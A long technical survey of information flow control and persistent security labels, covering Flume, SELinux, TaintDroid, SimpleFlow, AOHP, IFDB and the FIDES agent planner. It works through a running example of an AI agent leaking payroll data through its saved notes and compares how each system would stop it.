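A service with thousands of users would need thousands of tokens, so Flume also lets a process own a group of capabilities. When new users join, they add a capability to the group, and the service can immediately declassify their data. The registry also saves the groups. In the 2007 version, users couldn't remove a capability from a group after adding it.

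### Porting a wiki

To test Flume on real software, Krohn and colleagues ported MoinMoin, a wiki program with 91,000 lines of Python. Each MoinMoin page can have a list of the people allowed to read or change it. The program checks read permission in 41 places and write permission in 19, and one missing check can expose a private page. Public records showed at least five recent bugs that let people bypass these lists.

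In the Flume version, a new program of about 1,000 lines, `wikilaunch`, receives each request. It uses the visitor's login token to obtain their capabilities, then starts the wiki code with the tags of all the pages the visitor may read, but without the right to remove those tags. The wiki code can produce the page in any way, but only `wikilaunch` can send the result to the visitor's browser. Any file the wiki code saves has the same tags, and another visitor's session can't export it.

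The port changed about 1,000 of MoinMoin's 91,000 lines and left the Apache web server and the Python interpreter untouched. Krohn (2008) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Information flow control for secure web sites*, that with this division the trusted code has to change only when the security policy changes, not whenever someone adds a feature.

Three of the five known bugs were in the version of MoinMoin that the group ported. One was in a feature that the port disabled. The other two remained in the code, but the group confirmed that they no longer exposed private pages. Porting the wiki also revealed an undocumented leak. In the original wiki, a user named Bob could learn that a secret page called "ReasonsToFireBob" existed by trying to create a page with that name and failing.

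Some features stopped working after the port, including the search index and the hit counters, because they write information from many users' pages into shared files, which Flume blocked. Each feature would have needed its own program with the right to declassify, and the group didn't have time to write these. An agent store would probably have the same problem, since a search index over all notes contains information from every secret in them.

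The port was also slower:

| | MoinMoin | Flume version |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read per second | 33.2 | 18.8 |
| Pages changed per second | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Time to read one page | 117 ms | 156 ms |
| Time to change one page | 237 ms | 278 ms |

Throughput fell by 43% for reads and 34% for writes. Most of the extra time came from routing each request through the monitor. Opening an existing file took about 110 microseconds, compared with 3 on plain Linux. A single page read sent 753 requests to the monitor. Of these, 380 were attempts to open public files that didn't exist, mostly because Python looks in many places for its modules. Opening files and looking up their details accounted for 28 of the 39 extra milliseconds per page read.

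The 43% is therefore a poor guide to how much labels would slow an agent. At these speeds, an agent that opens 20 notes would lose about 2 milliseconds, far less than the time a language model takes to write a reply.

### What the proof covers

Krohn and Tromer later proved in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* that Flume's rules for processes prevent leaks. They proved noninterference, which means that nothing a process with a secret tag does can affect what a process without that tag sees. The proof exempts processes that own the right to remove the tag, because declassification is supposed to let information through.

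The proof is about a mathematical model of Flume, in which processes can create tags, change labels, send and receive messages, start new processes, give up capabilities and exit. It holds for any programs, including hostile ones, that communicate only through those operations.

The model doesn't include the file system. Krohn and Tromer remark that files can be thought of as passive processes, so reading and writing a file's contents might fit the rules for messages. But the model has no operations for opening files or listing directories, no extended attributes and no login tokens. It also starts with no tags, so it doesn't describe a machine that restarts with labeled files already on its disk. The proof therefore supports the rules that Flume applies when data moves between processes, but doesn't show that stored data comes back with the right label.

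Krohn and Tromer also exclude leaks through timing and shared hardware, and they don't show that Flume's actual code follows the model. The code departs from the model in how it numbers processes. If a system numbers its processes in order, a process with a secret can signal the number 5 by starting five new processes. A process without the tag starts one process before and one after, and the gap between their numbers reveals the 5. The proof instead requires random numbers, drawn from separate pools for processes with different labels, but Flume's code drew them from a single shared pool. This breaks the strict definition of noninterference, although an attacker would find it very hard to exploit, because two random draws from a very large pool almost never coincide.

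The result still matters when choosing whether labels should change automatically or on request. Krohn and Tromer estimate that cooperating programs could leak thousands of bits per second on Asbestos, where receiving a message can raise a process's label automatically. The proof rules out that leak in any system that follows Flume's model.

### Trusting all of Linux

Flume's own trusted code is about 21,500 lines, more than HiStar's entire kernel. Flume also depends on the Linux kernel, which is many times larger, but this lets it use other people's work on Linux, such as drivers for new hardware. Krohn and colleagues say that Flume's security requires a machine with no bug that gives an attacker superuser rights. Even without such a bug, programs can still leak information by filling up the disk, a channel that HiStar tries to close with quotas.

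*Decentralized Information Flow Control on a Cluster* (Cliffer, 2007) modifies Flume so that labels accompany data sent from one computer to another. This works only if the same trusted party maintains the system software on all the computers, because one computer can't reliably check that another is enforcing the labels.

An attacker with superuser rights could bypass Flume's rules, because the files are ordinary Linux files that an unconfined superuser process can open directly, without going through the monitor. Krohn and colleagues note that this access is also useful to administrators, who may need to repair or back up the system. A backup made this way keeps the labels only if the backup program also copies the extended attributes.

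## File labels on Linux and Android: SELinux, TaintDroid and AOHP

Most agents save their notes in an ordinary file system, which can already store a label with each file. On Linux the label goes in an extended attribute, where Flume also stored its labels. Many Linux machines already have a security label on every file because they run SELinux, an access-control system built into the kernel. But the label is attached to the file and doesn't follow the data when a program reads the file and writes the contents somewhere else.

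### From Flask to SELinux

SELinux's labels come from Flask, a research operating system of the 1990s. Flask gives each file a security context, a short text that describes the file for security purposes. According to *File Server* (Smalley, 1999), each file system contains a table that gives every context a number, called a persistent identifier, and records the number for each file and directory. Because the table is inside the file system, the labels survive when someone moves the whole file system to another machine.

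Unlike HiStar, Flask lets a program change a file's label in place, which can be much faster than making a copy. The change needs three permissions: for the program to take files out of the old context, for the program to put files into the new context, and for a file to go from the old context to the new. Flask also rechecks any program that already has the file open, and revokes its access if the new label forbids it.

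The first release of SELinux, in 2000, used persistent numbers to identify file labels. Morris recounts in *Filesystem Labeling in SELinux* that the developers later replaced these numbers with the text of the label, stored in an extended attribute called `security.selinux`. The text is still readable on another machine, whereas a number such as a user ID may refer to someone else there.

The context of `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds a machine's password data, is `system_u:object_r:shadow_t`. The three parts are an identity, a role and a type. Processes also have contexts, and SELinux's policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. In Morris's example, the kernel stops a process of type `staff_t` from reading the password file because the policy doesn't let `staff_t` read `shadow_t`.

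### Where a new file's context comes from

When a process creates a file, SELinux looks for a rule that matches the types of the process and the directory. In Morris's example, a `staff_t` process creates a file in `/tmp`, which has the type `tmp_t`, and a rule gives the new file the type `staff_tmp_t`. If no rule matches, the file gets the context of its directory. Some privileged programs can choose the context themselves.

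In SELinux, a new file's label does not depend on what the process creating it has read. Reading a file doesn't change the process's type either. A process normally changes type by running another program. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* illustrates this with the command for changing a password.

Suppose an SELinux policy lets an agent of type `agent_t` read files of type `payroll_t` and write to a folder of type `notes_t`. If the agent reads a payroll file and then saves a note in the folder, the note gets the type `notes_t`. SELinux then treats it like every other note there, even if it contains payroll data.

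An administrator could prevent Tuesday's email by giving payroll work its own process type, `payroll_agent_t`, with no network access. A rule would give the notes written by that process the type `payroll_note_t`, which ordinary agents couldn't read. This works, but someone has to know before the session starts that the agent will need the payroll file. SELinux's optional multi-level policy, which adds secrecy levels, has the same limitation because reading a file doesn't raise a process's level.

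### TaintDroid: a label on every variable, one label per file

TaintDroid is a modified version of Android that labels private data and follows it through apps, a technique called taint tracking. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) built it to find out what downloaded apps do with locations, contacts and phone numbers. Each label has 32 bits, one per tag, so TaintDroid can combine two labels with a single bitwise OR.

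Android apps at the time ran inside an interpreter, a program that carries out an app's instructions one at a time. TaintDroid's interpreter keeps a label for each variable. If an app adds b and c and stores the result in a, then

label(a) becomes label(b) ⊔ label(c)

If the app instead stores a constant in a, label(a) becomes empty. Labeling each variable is much more precise than labeling whole processes, as HiStar and Flume do. An app that has read the address book can still save a game score with an empty label, as long as it didn't calculate the score from the contacts.

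TaintDroid loses this precision when an app writes to a file, because it saves only one label per file, in the file's extended attributes. It updates the label when an app writes to the file and applies it to all data that any app later reads from the file. If an app adds one phone number to its file of game scores, every score it reads back has the phone-number tag.

Enck and colleagues found whole-file labels useful for the address book, which Android keeps in a database file. They tagged the file, and everything apps read from it then counted as contact data. They hadn't found a source of private data for which these labels were too coarse, but they accepted that one might exist. An agent's memory would be such a source if it were a single database file. In the earlier example, where 10 of 200 notes were derived from secrets, all 200 would come back with the secrets' tags.

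TaintDroid originally gave each message between apps one label. The later version, described in the 2014 journal paper *TaintDroid* by Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, can instead record the position and length of each labeled part of a message. A file could have a similar list of labeled parts. The paper mentions finer labels for files as a possibility that would use more memory and slow the system, but TaintDroid kept one label per file.

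TaintDroid reports leaks but doesn't block them. Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps for about 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections that contained private data, and the researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate. Fifteen of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. These results show that the labels work while data moves through running apps, but not how often data read back from a file still had the correct label, because the researchers counted connections and didn't break them down by the route the data took.

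TaintDroid tracks data through copying and calculation, but not through decisions based on that data. If an app checks whether the payroll total is above 400,000 and writes "yes" to a file, the label on "yes" is empty because "yes" is a constant. Enck and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. They point out that an app that hides data this way is probably malicious, and that other tools might detect it by analysing its code.

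Even an agent with no malicious intent would lose labels under TaintDroid. Most agents send their context to a language model on someone else's server. TaintDroid would flag the context as it left the phone, but the model's reply would arrive as new network data with an empty label. If the reply repeated the payroll figure and the agent saved it in a note, the note's label would be empty too. Labeling the whole process avoids this, because the process keeps its label while it waits for the reply.

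### SimpleFlow: one bit per process and per file

SimpleFlow labels whole processes and saves the label with the files they write. Petullo (2016) published it as a patch to the Linux kernel's code in *simple information-flow-based security module for Linux*. Its label is a single bit, so a file is either confidential or not. The project's page, *SimpleFlow*, recommends it for teaching, security competitions and research on insiders who steal data, and does not claim that it matches HiStar.

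With SimpleFlow, the payroll example goes like this:

1. An administrator marks the payroll file by setting the extended attribute `security.simple-flow.confidential` to "true".
2. On Monday the agent reads the file, and the kernel marks the agent's process as tainted.
3. The agent writes the note, and the kernel sets the same attribute on the note.
4. On Tuesday a new, untainted process opens the note. The kernel loads the mark from the disk, and when the process reads the note, it becomes tainted.
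5. The agent emails the supplier, and the kernel sets a bit in the header of each network packet it sends.

The bit is the "evil bit" from an April Fools' Day internet standard of 2003. By default SimpleFlow sends the packets, and a firewall has to recognise the bit and block them. Johnson, Lass and Petullo (2016), in *Studying Naive Users and the Insider Threat with SimpleFlow*, explain that blocking someone at the first suspicious act makes it harder to learn what they intended. If the packets reach another machine that runs SimpleFlow in the same mode, its kernel taints the receiving process, so the mark can travel between computers.

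A firewall that dropped every marked packet would also stop a tainted agent from reaching a language model on an outside server, so the administrator would have to make an exception for that server.

SimpleFlow has only one bit, so it can't distinguish payroll data that may go to the accountant from medical data that may go to the doctor. The bit also spreads quickly. When a tainted process creates a file, the kernel marks both the file and its directory, because the presence or absence of files can encode a message. Any ordinary program that then lists the directory becomes tainted. Once Monday's agent has created its payroll note, every agent that lists the notes folder is tainted, even if it only opens the note about the coffee machine, which is close to treating every read from the store as a read of secret data.

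An administrator can prevent this by setting the attribute on a folder to "never", which makes the kernel block tainted processes from creating files there. The agent would then need a separate folder for confidential notes.

The administrator can also mark a program as trusted. A trusted program doesn't become tainted when it reads confidential files, and if a tainted process starts one, the kernel clears the taint. This is how SimpleFlow declassifies data. It is risky because a tainted agent could start a trusted program with the payroll figure in its command line, and the program could then send the figure out in unmarked packets. Flume's "setlabel" files are safer because they fix the command in advance.

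### What happens to the attributes when a file moves

Backups of Flume's files can lose their labels, and so can other copies. The table shows what usually happens on Linux without taint tracking, though details can vary with the version of the tool and the kind of attribute.

| Operation | Extended attributes |
|---|---|
| `mv` within one file system | kept |
| `mv` to another file system | kept if the destination supports them |
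| `cp` | lost by default; `cp -a` tries to keep them |
| GNU `tar` | lost by default; `--xattrs` is needed to save and to restore them |
| `star` with its `-xattr` option | kept |
| `git` commit and checkout | lost |
| Upload of a single file to a website | lost |
| Copy to a FAT memory card | lost |
| Moving the whole disk to another machine | kept |

Within one file system, `mv` changes only a file's name or directory, so the file keeps its attributes. `cp` creates a new file, and SELinux assigns its context by the usual rules for new files. Copying the payroll file into the notes folder with a plain `cp` therefore produces a copy with the type `notes_t`. Git saves a file's contents, its name and whether it is executable, but not its other attributes. An upload normally sends only the contents and perhaps the name.

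Morris recommends `star`, an archiving program, for backing up SELinux machines because it can save the contexts. He also notes that NFS didn't send labels over the network at the time. NFS version 4.2 later added this, but the client and server must both support it.

FAT, an old format common on memory cards, has no extended attributes. SELinux therefore gives every file on such a card the same context, which exists only in the kernel's memory. Enck and colleagues, who developed TaintDroid, instead reformatted the card as ext2, a Linux format that supports extended attributes. They then found that ext2's permissions stopped some apps from sharing files through the card as expected, so they had to let every app read and write all new files there.

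If SimpleFlow's kernel can't save the mark, it logs a warning and lets the process go ahead with the write. The mark then stays in memory only until the kernel discards its record of the file.

Taint tracking makes some of the other label losses harmless. On SimpleFlow, `cp` becomes tainted when it reads the payroll file, so the kernel marks the copy regardless of the options the user chose. The same applies to `tar`, although one confidential file makes the whole archive confidential, along with everything later unpacked from it. Files still lose their labels when they are uploaded, copied to memory cards or moved to machines without SimpleFlow. An agent that saves its notes through an online service would lose the labels on every write, unless the service had its own place to store them.

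The agent also mustn't be able to remove the label. On Linux, any program with permission to write to a file can also change its `user.` attributes, so an agent could delete a label stored there from its own notes. SimpleFlow uses a `security.` attribute, which only a process with administrator rights can change.

### AOHP: placeholders instead of secrets

AOHP, the Android Open Harness Project, is a version of Android for phones on which an agent operates the apps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe it in *AOHP* (2026) as building on TaintDroid's line of work, but it adds a different protection by trying to keep secrets out of the agent's context altogether.

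When the agent opens a page, file or message containing private data, AOHP replaces each private value with a placeholder such as `<home-address:uuid>`, where "uuid" stands for a unique code. It stores the value itself in a protected vault. To use a value, the agent sends a request to a trusted program, which checks the policy, asks the user for approval if necessary, and carries out the request. If the result is still sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder.

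In the payroll example, the agent's note would contain a placeholder instead of the payroll total. On Tuesday the agent could put the placeholder in its email, but the trusted program would have to approve the email before filling in the number. The placeholder acts as a persistent label, and it would survive `cp`, `git` and an upload because it is part of the text. A copy of the note on another machine would not reveal the total without the vault.

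AOHP's weak point is recognising private data. App developers can mark sensitive fields, and AOHP uses detection rules for everything else. These rules detect card numbers easily but have trouble with figures such as a packaging budget that someone calculated from the payroll. Any number the rules miss enters the agent's context as ordinary text.

AOHP also tracks taint. Zhao and colleagues say that taint metadata follows a private value through copying, transformation, combination and transfer, and that AOHP checks tainted data before anything displays, stores, submits or transmits it. But the paper doesn't explain whether the metadata is saved with the file, in an extended attribute or elsewhere, or how a later session would retrieve it. AOHP does look for private values again when the agent reads files or system memory, which might catch a value that has lost its label.

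The evaluation doesn't settle this. Zhao and colleagues tested the protections on one payment app, which they had built for the purpose and whose sensitive fields they had marked. AOHP passed all five checks:

- the agent saw placeholders in place of account, card, phone and transaction details
- ordinary buttons and files worked without extra approval
- payments and the sharing of sensitive files required the user's consent
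- AOHP refused requests that the policy didn't cover
- notifications about transactions hid the sensitive fields and kept their taint metadata

None of the checks has an agent save a private value and read it back in a later session. One task in the paper's separate set of 30 everyday tasks comes closer. The agent receives a text message with Alice's mobile number and saves the number as a contact, and in a second stage it has to give the last four digits. But the task tests memory, so the agent succeeds by revealing the digits.

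## IFDB: labels on database rows

An agent that keeps its notes in a database needs finer labels than a file system provides, because one label on the whole database file would restrict every note in it. *IFDB* (Schultz and Liskov, 2013) describes a database that separately labels each row, which is one record in a table, such as a note or a payment.

IFDB is a modified version of PostgreSQL, an open-source database. It is meant for applications that have access to many people's data, where a single bug can expose everyone's records. In his doctoral thesis, *Decentralized information flow control for databases*, Schultz (2012) argues that databases left applications to protect users from each other. He knew of no earlier comprehensive attempt to give a database the kind of control found in HiStar and Flume, in which users can create their own tags.

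### How a row gets its label

*LWeb* (2019), a paper on a later system for labeled web applications, summarises IFDB's design. The database stores a secrecy label and an integrity label as extra data next to each row. The application also has a label, its "contamination level", which reflects what it has read.

The design needs to track labels in both the database and the application, so that data keeps its label when a program copies a row into a variable and when it saves the data. Schultz and Liskov therefore also extended PHP and Python, two languages used to write websites, to track labels while a program runs.

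With Flume's sets of tags, the simplest rules for a database of this kind are:

- a row r that process p inserts gets p's label, so S(r) = S(p)
- a query by p uses only rows with S(r) ⊆ S(p), and leaves out all others
- the result has the label S(p)
- p may change or delete r only if S(r) = S(p)

The last rule combines two requirements. To find the row, p must be allowed to read it, so S(r) ⊆ S(p). Anyone who can read the row can see the change, so S(p) ⊆ S(r). Together, these require the labels to be equal.

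A database could instead return every matching row and raise the process's label to the join of the rows' labels. One search over all the notes would then give an agent every tag in the store. Schultz presents IFDB's model, Query by Label, as a way for an application to set limits on the confidentiality and integrity of the data it obtains. A careless search then can't return data outside those limits.

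For integrity labels the comparison is reversed, as in Flume, and becomes I(p) ⊆ I(r). An agent with the integrity tag "staff" would get only notes that staff had vouched for, and a note copied from a stranger's web page would not appear in its results.

### One query, two answers

In an invented example, a company keeps a table called `costs` with four rows:

| id | item | amount | label |
|---|---|---|---|
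| 1 | Packaging | 7,500 | {} |
| 2 | Payroll | 412,000 | {payroll} |
| 3 | Cover for sick staff | 6,000 | {medical} |
| 4 | Pay of staff on sick leave | 18,000 | {payroll, medical} |

Process A has the label {} and process B has {payroll}. Both run the same query, `SELECT id, amount FROM costs`.

| Row | Process A, {} | Process B, {payroll} |
|---|---|---|
| 1, {} | returned | returned |
| 2, {payroll} | left out | returned |
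| 3, {medical} | left out | left out |
| 4, {payroll, medical} | left out | left out |
| Label of the result | {} | {payroll} |

Row 4 requires both tags, so B doesn't get it. Neither process gets an error message or a note that rows are missing, because either would reveal that hidden rows exist.

B's result has the label {payroll} even if it contains no payroll row. If B asks for every cost above 500,000 and gets nothing back, B still learns that payroll is at most 500,000. If the database labeled the result with the join of the labels on the rows in it, the empty result would have the label {}, and B could send that fact to anyone.

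These rules stop the payroll leak much as HiStar's do, except that Tuesday's agent doesn't find the note unless it first adds "payroll" to its label. The notes already in the table keep their own labels, whereas TaintDroid has a single label for each file.

As on HiStar and Flume, though, any harmless note that Monday's agent saves after reading the payroll row gets {payroll} too.

### Totals over mixed labels

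The database has to filter out hidden rows before it computes the sum in `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM costs`, because a total that included them would reveal something about them. A gets 7,500, B gets 419,500, and a process with both tags gets 443,500.

Each total is correct for the rows it includes, but only the last is the company's total cost. B cannot tell that 24,000 is missing, so an agent in B's position might report 419,500 as the full figure. A warning that the total may be incomplete is safe only if the database attaches it to every answer, including complete ones.

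A query result may also be more sensitive than any of the rows it came from. GCSB's *Databases* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, notes that query results often need a marking that reflects the retrieved data as a whole. Joining the rows' labels can't produce that marking if only the combination is secret. A thousand public delivery records, each labeled {}, might together show which factory is about to close, but the join of their labels is still {}. Such cases would need a separate rule.

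### When a constraint reveals a hidden row

Databases enforce constraints, which are rules that the data must satisfy. A uniqueness constraint, for example, requires every row to have a different value in some column. Constraints cause problems for labels because the database checks each constraint against all rows, including those the process can't read.

Suppose project names must be unique, and a row for the project "Merger" has the label {board}. An employee's process with the label {} tries to insert a project with the same name. If the database refuses because the name already exists, the employee learns about the merger. The wiki that Krohn and colleagues ported to Flume leaked information in the same way when a user tried to create a page that already existed.

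*Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of lecture slides on databases with secrecy levels, gives a similar example with a user who tries to insert a salary record for Ann. The slides' answer is polyinstantiation, which means that the database accepts the new row and keeps both. Each user still sees one consistent table:

| Project | Budget | Label | Visible to {} | Visible to {board} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
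| Merger | 2,000,000 | {board} | no | yes |
| Merger | 300 | {} | yes | yes |

The drawback affects users with more access. A board member's process now gets two rows for "Merger", and a program that expected one may fail or pick the wrong budget. The program can use the labels to choose, but the more secret row isn't necessarily the right one, since it may just be older.

The reverse conflict can also arise, when a process with more tags inserts a name that a public row already has. Overwriting the public row would leak, because everyone could see it change. Refusing the insert would not leak anything, because the process is allowed to know about the public row. *Multilevel Security (MLS)* rejects both options. That seems too strict for an agent's notes, since an agent whose insert is refused can choose another name.

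Row numbers from a shared counter can leak in the same way as consecutive process numbers, and random numbers avoid the problem here too.

### References to hidden rows

A foreign key is a column that refers to a row in another table. Each row in a table of contracts might contain a supplier's number, and the database rejects a contract if that supplier isn't in the suppliers table. A technical report from the US National Computer Security Center (NCSC) on databases with secrecy levels covers both kinds of constraint and the covert channels they can create.

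Foreign keys leak information about hidden rows in two ways. An unlabeled process could insert contracts for suppliers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and learn from the errors which supplier numbers exist, including hidden ones. It could also try to delete a supplier it can see. If the database refuses because a contract still refers to that supplier, and the process can't see one, it learns that a secret contract exists.

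A database can close both leaks by treating rows that a process can't read as missing. The insert then fails whether the supplier is hidden or doesn't exist. The deletion succeeds, but it leaves the secret contract referring to a supplier that no longer exists, which the foreign key was supposed to prevent. Deleting the contract as well would be worse, because a process could then destroy data it isn't allowed to see.

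The alternative is to allow the check only if the process has the right to remove the tags that the check would reveal. A purchasing program with the right to declassify secret contracts could be told that one exists. An ordinary process couldn't delete any supplier that might have a secret contract, and would get the same refusal whether or not one existed. This keeps the references intact but requires deciding in advance which suppliers might have secret contracts.

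Schultz and Liskov say that IFDB handles integrity constraints and transactions without introducing covert channels. *LWeb* objects that IFDB has no formalization and no clear argument for its security. *LWeb* describes a competing system, but the objection is serious because mistakes in this area are easy to make. LWeb's own machine-checked model proved important for policies in which one field's value determines another field's label, which were tricky to get right. Flume does have a proof for the messages between its processes.

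### A transaction whose label rises

A transaction is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. Other processes see the changes only when the transaction commits. If it is cancelled, none of them happen. A program can use this choice to leak a secret:

1. A process with the label {} starts a transaction and inserts a harmless row, which gets the label {}.
2. The process adds "payroll" to its label.
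3. It reads the payroll total.
4. It commits if the total is above 400,000 and cancels otherwise.

A process inserts a harmless row, then reads the secret payroll total and keeps or removes the row depending on whether that total is above 400,000. Each step obeys the rules for reading and writing, but any unlabeled process can learn the answer by checking whether the row appeared.

To prevent this leak, the database also requires that, at commit time, the process's label be a subset of the label of every row the transaction wrote. Here {payroll} is not a subset of {}, so whatever the total is, the database refuses to commit and the row never appears.

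The rule also blocks legitimate programs. Suppose an agent has to update a public staff list and a payroll table together. It can commit the public change before adding the tag and updating payroll, but if the payroll update fails, the two tables will be inconsistent. A trusted program can keep both changes in one transaction by removing the tag before it commits, but this is declassification, and the program must have the right to do it.

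Locks are harder to handle. A transaction can lock a row to stop others from changing it in the meantime. If a payroll transaction could lock a public row, an unlabeled process would have to wait for it, and the length of the wait could be used to send that process a message. The database could always let the unlabeled process go first, but then the payroll transaction might have to restart repeatedly and, on a busy system, might never finish.

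### Views that remove tags

A view is a saved query that other programs can use like a table. Views are a convenient place for declassification because the query fixes what data the view returns. The payroll department could create a view that returns only the monthly total and give the view the right to remove "payroll". An unlabeled agent that reads the view gets 412,000 with the label {}, but can't read the table behind it. Flume's "setlabel" files also allow declassification, but use a fixed command instead of a fixed query.

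Removing one tag leaves the others in place. If the view ran over the `costs` table and had the right to remove only "payroll", it could release row 2 to process A, but a process would still need {medical} to read row 4.

Views also make up for IFDB's lack of labels on individual fields, a limit noted in *LWeb*. A staff table with names, job titles and salaries would have {payroll} on every row, so nobody could look up a job title without taking on the tag. A view could release the names and titles without the salaries. *LWeb* instead supports a label for each field, and can use an existing field as a label, so it doesn't need a separate label column. It also works with an unmodified database.

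Even if the view releases only totals, as intended, a reviewer still has to consider what someone could work out from them over time. If the total is 412,000 in May and 416,200 in June, and one person joined in between, anyone who knows that no other salary changed can calculate that the newcomer earns 4,200 a month. A view that lets users choose the department is riskier, since some departments have only one employee.

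### Two web applications and a 1% slowdown

Schultz and Liskov ported two web applications to IFDB, which caught several security bugs in them and prevented the leaks. Like Flume's wiki, this supports the case for labels because the application's own checks had failed. However, two applications are a small sample, and web applications run queries that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent may write a new query each time.

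IFDB matched PostgreSQL's throughput for a real web application. On a benchmark based on TPC-C, a standard test that simulates a wholesaler's orders, its throughput was about 1% lower. Flume's wiki slowed down far more, mostly because Flume sent every request to open a file through a separate program. IFDB is built into the database, which already has to examine each row to answer a query.

The work needed to adapt an application can vary a lot. Porting the wiki to Flume changed about 1,000 lines of its code. *Practical information flow for legacy web applications* presents LabelFlow, a PHP extension that also tracks labels through stored data. It reports changing only 50 to 100 lines in each of three large applications (MediaWiki, WordPress and OpenCart). In *Information Flow Control for Large Scale Data Repository Architectures*, Merrill (2015) considered labels for Dataverse, a research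 data-sharing program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. He ruled out any method that required annotating every line and proposed Flume's model instead.

### Why row-level access control isn't enough

Several current databases can hide rows from particular users, and some use labels to do it. HCL Software's *How security labels control access* documents one such system. If labels are sets, a user may read a row only if the user's set includes every element of the row's set. This is the test S(r) ⊆ S(p) again, so A and B would see the same rows of the `costs` table as before.

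HCL's system also has labels arranged as a tree, such as departments within divisions. A user can read a row if they hold any one of the elements in its label, or something above that element in the tree. Adding an element to a row's label can therefore let more people read the row, unlike adding a secrecy tag, which can only reduce the number of readers. A program that combined two tree labels by taking their union would therefore weaken the protection.

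PostgreSQL has an optional module that connects it to SELinux. According to Crunchy Data's *sepgsql*, the module compares the requester's label with the label of the table or function they want to use.

Access control differs from IFDB in what happens after data is read. As Merrill puts it, access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. If an agent copies the payroll total into a table of ordinary notes, the copy loses its restriction, as it does with SELinux's file types.

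Access control can leak even when it is only used to decide who may read what. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* points out that much of the earlier research considered only attackers who use `SELECT`, and ignored what attackers could learn from commands that change data. The duplicate project name leaks information in this way, even if the row is hidden from every query.

IFDB's protection extends only to programs that track its labels. If an agent exports its notes to a spreadsheet with an ordinary tool, the spreadsheet contains the payroll figure but not the tag. Data is also unprotected when an agent connects to the database from software other than the extended PHP and Python, unless that software keeps the label with each result and checks it before sending anything out.

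## FIDES and NeuroTaint: labels that end with the run, and labels saved with memory

A labeled database protects an agent's notes only if the agent program also keeps track of the labels after reading them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that does this. A planner is the part of an agent program that decides at each step whether to query the language model, call a tool or give a final answer. FIDES checks labels before every tool call and can block the call, but its labels last for only one run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that saves labels with the agent's memory. NeuroTaint checks the labels after the agent has acted, so it can't block anything.

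### How the context label grows

In FIDES, a sensitivity label can be the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set is more restrictive, so the join of two labels is their intersection. If the payroll file is labeled {manager, accountant} and the supplier's price quote is labeled {manager, supplier}, only the manager may read a text that draws on both.

The simplest planner in the paper keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins each new message's label to it, as *Tether* does when an agent reads a file. The model reads the whole conversation each time, so its reply gets that label too, as does any tool call in the reply. In the payroll example, the label would grow like this:

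| New message | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | everyone | everyone |
| The payroll file | {manager, accountant} | {manager, accountant} |
| The supplier's quote | {manager, supplier} | {manager} |

FIDES allows an email only if every recipient is in the label of the data being sent. After the third message, the agent can't even send the supplier its own quote.

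Costa and colleagues measured what this costs on AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed with the model GPT-4o when nobody was attacking them:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planner, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Simple planner, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

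With checks on, the simple planner failed at most Slack tasks because it had usually read something untrusted before it needed to act. It did better on Travel tasks, where the policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential gets out. The experiments mainly tested integrity labels, but sensitivity labels accumulate the same way. Persistent labels would probably make the problem worse, because the agent would also pick up labels from old notes.

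### Keeping a secret out of the context

FIDES does better than the simple planner in three of the four groups because it can hide data from the model. If a tool result would raise the context label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also call a second language model, which has no tools, to process the contents and put the answer in a new variable.

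This could solve a problem that HiStar, Flume and IFDB all have, where every note an agent writes after opening the payroll file gets the payroll label. With variables, Monday's session could go like this:

1. The agent opens the payroll file, and FIDES puts the contents in a variable. The context label doesn't change.
2. The second model calculates the packaging budget. The answer goes into another variable, which has the payroll file's label.
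3. The agent saves that variable as a note, and the note gets the same label.
4. The agent writes a note about the coffee machine. Its context has never contained payroll data, so this note has no payroll restriction.

Costa and colleagues did not test this use. In their experiments, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, never for confidential data.

Sometimes the agent needs to know what is in a variable to decide what to do next. It can open the variable, which raises the context label, or it can ask the second model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the type of the answer in its label, and a policy can let a yes-or-no answer through because it contains only one bit. Such a policy would need to limit the number of questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to work out any whole number up to a million, including the payroll total.

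Like TaintDroid, FIDES doesn't track what the agent's decisions reveal, for example when the agent emails the supplier only if the payroll total is low. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing these leaks would essentially mean forbidding the agent from calling any tool that may write public data after it has called any tool that may read secret data. That restriction is the same as the event-order rule and would block the same useful work.

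*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up system, Prudentia, that tries to stop the agent from raising its own label needlessly. Prudentia tells the model which labels and policies apply, and requires it to justify opening a variable. The agent can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help. Prudentia deliberately doesn't let the user give a similar general permission to declassify secrets, because whether a secret may be released depends too much on the situation.

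### What happens to the labels when the run ends

Cai and colleagues say that labels like those in FIDES disappear when a session ends unless something saves them. This is true of FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it, although their mathematical model comes close to having persistent labels.

The model includes a store that tools can read and write, and a function τ that gives the label of each item x in it. Suppose the agent calls a tool f. Let R(f) be the items the tool may read and W(f) the items it may write. After the call, each item in W(f) gets the label

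τ(x) = (join of τ(y) for all y in R(f)) ⊔ (label of the call) ⊔ (labels of its arguments)

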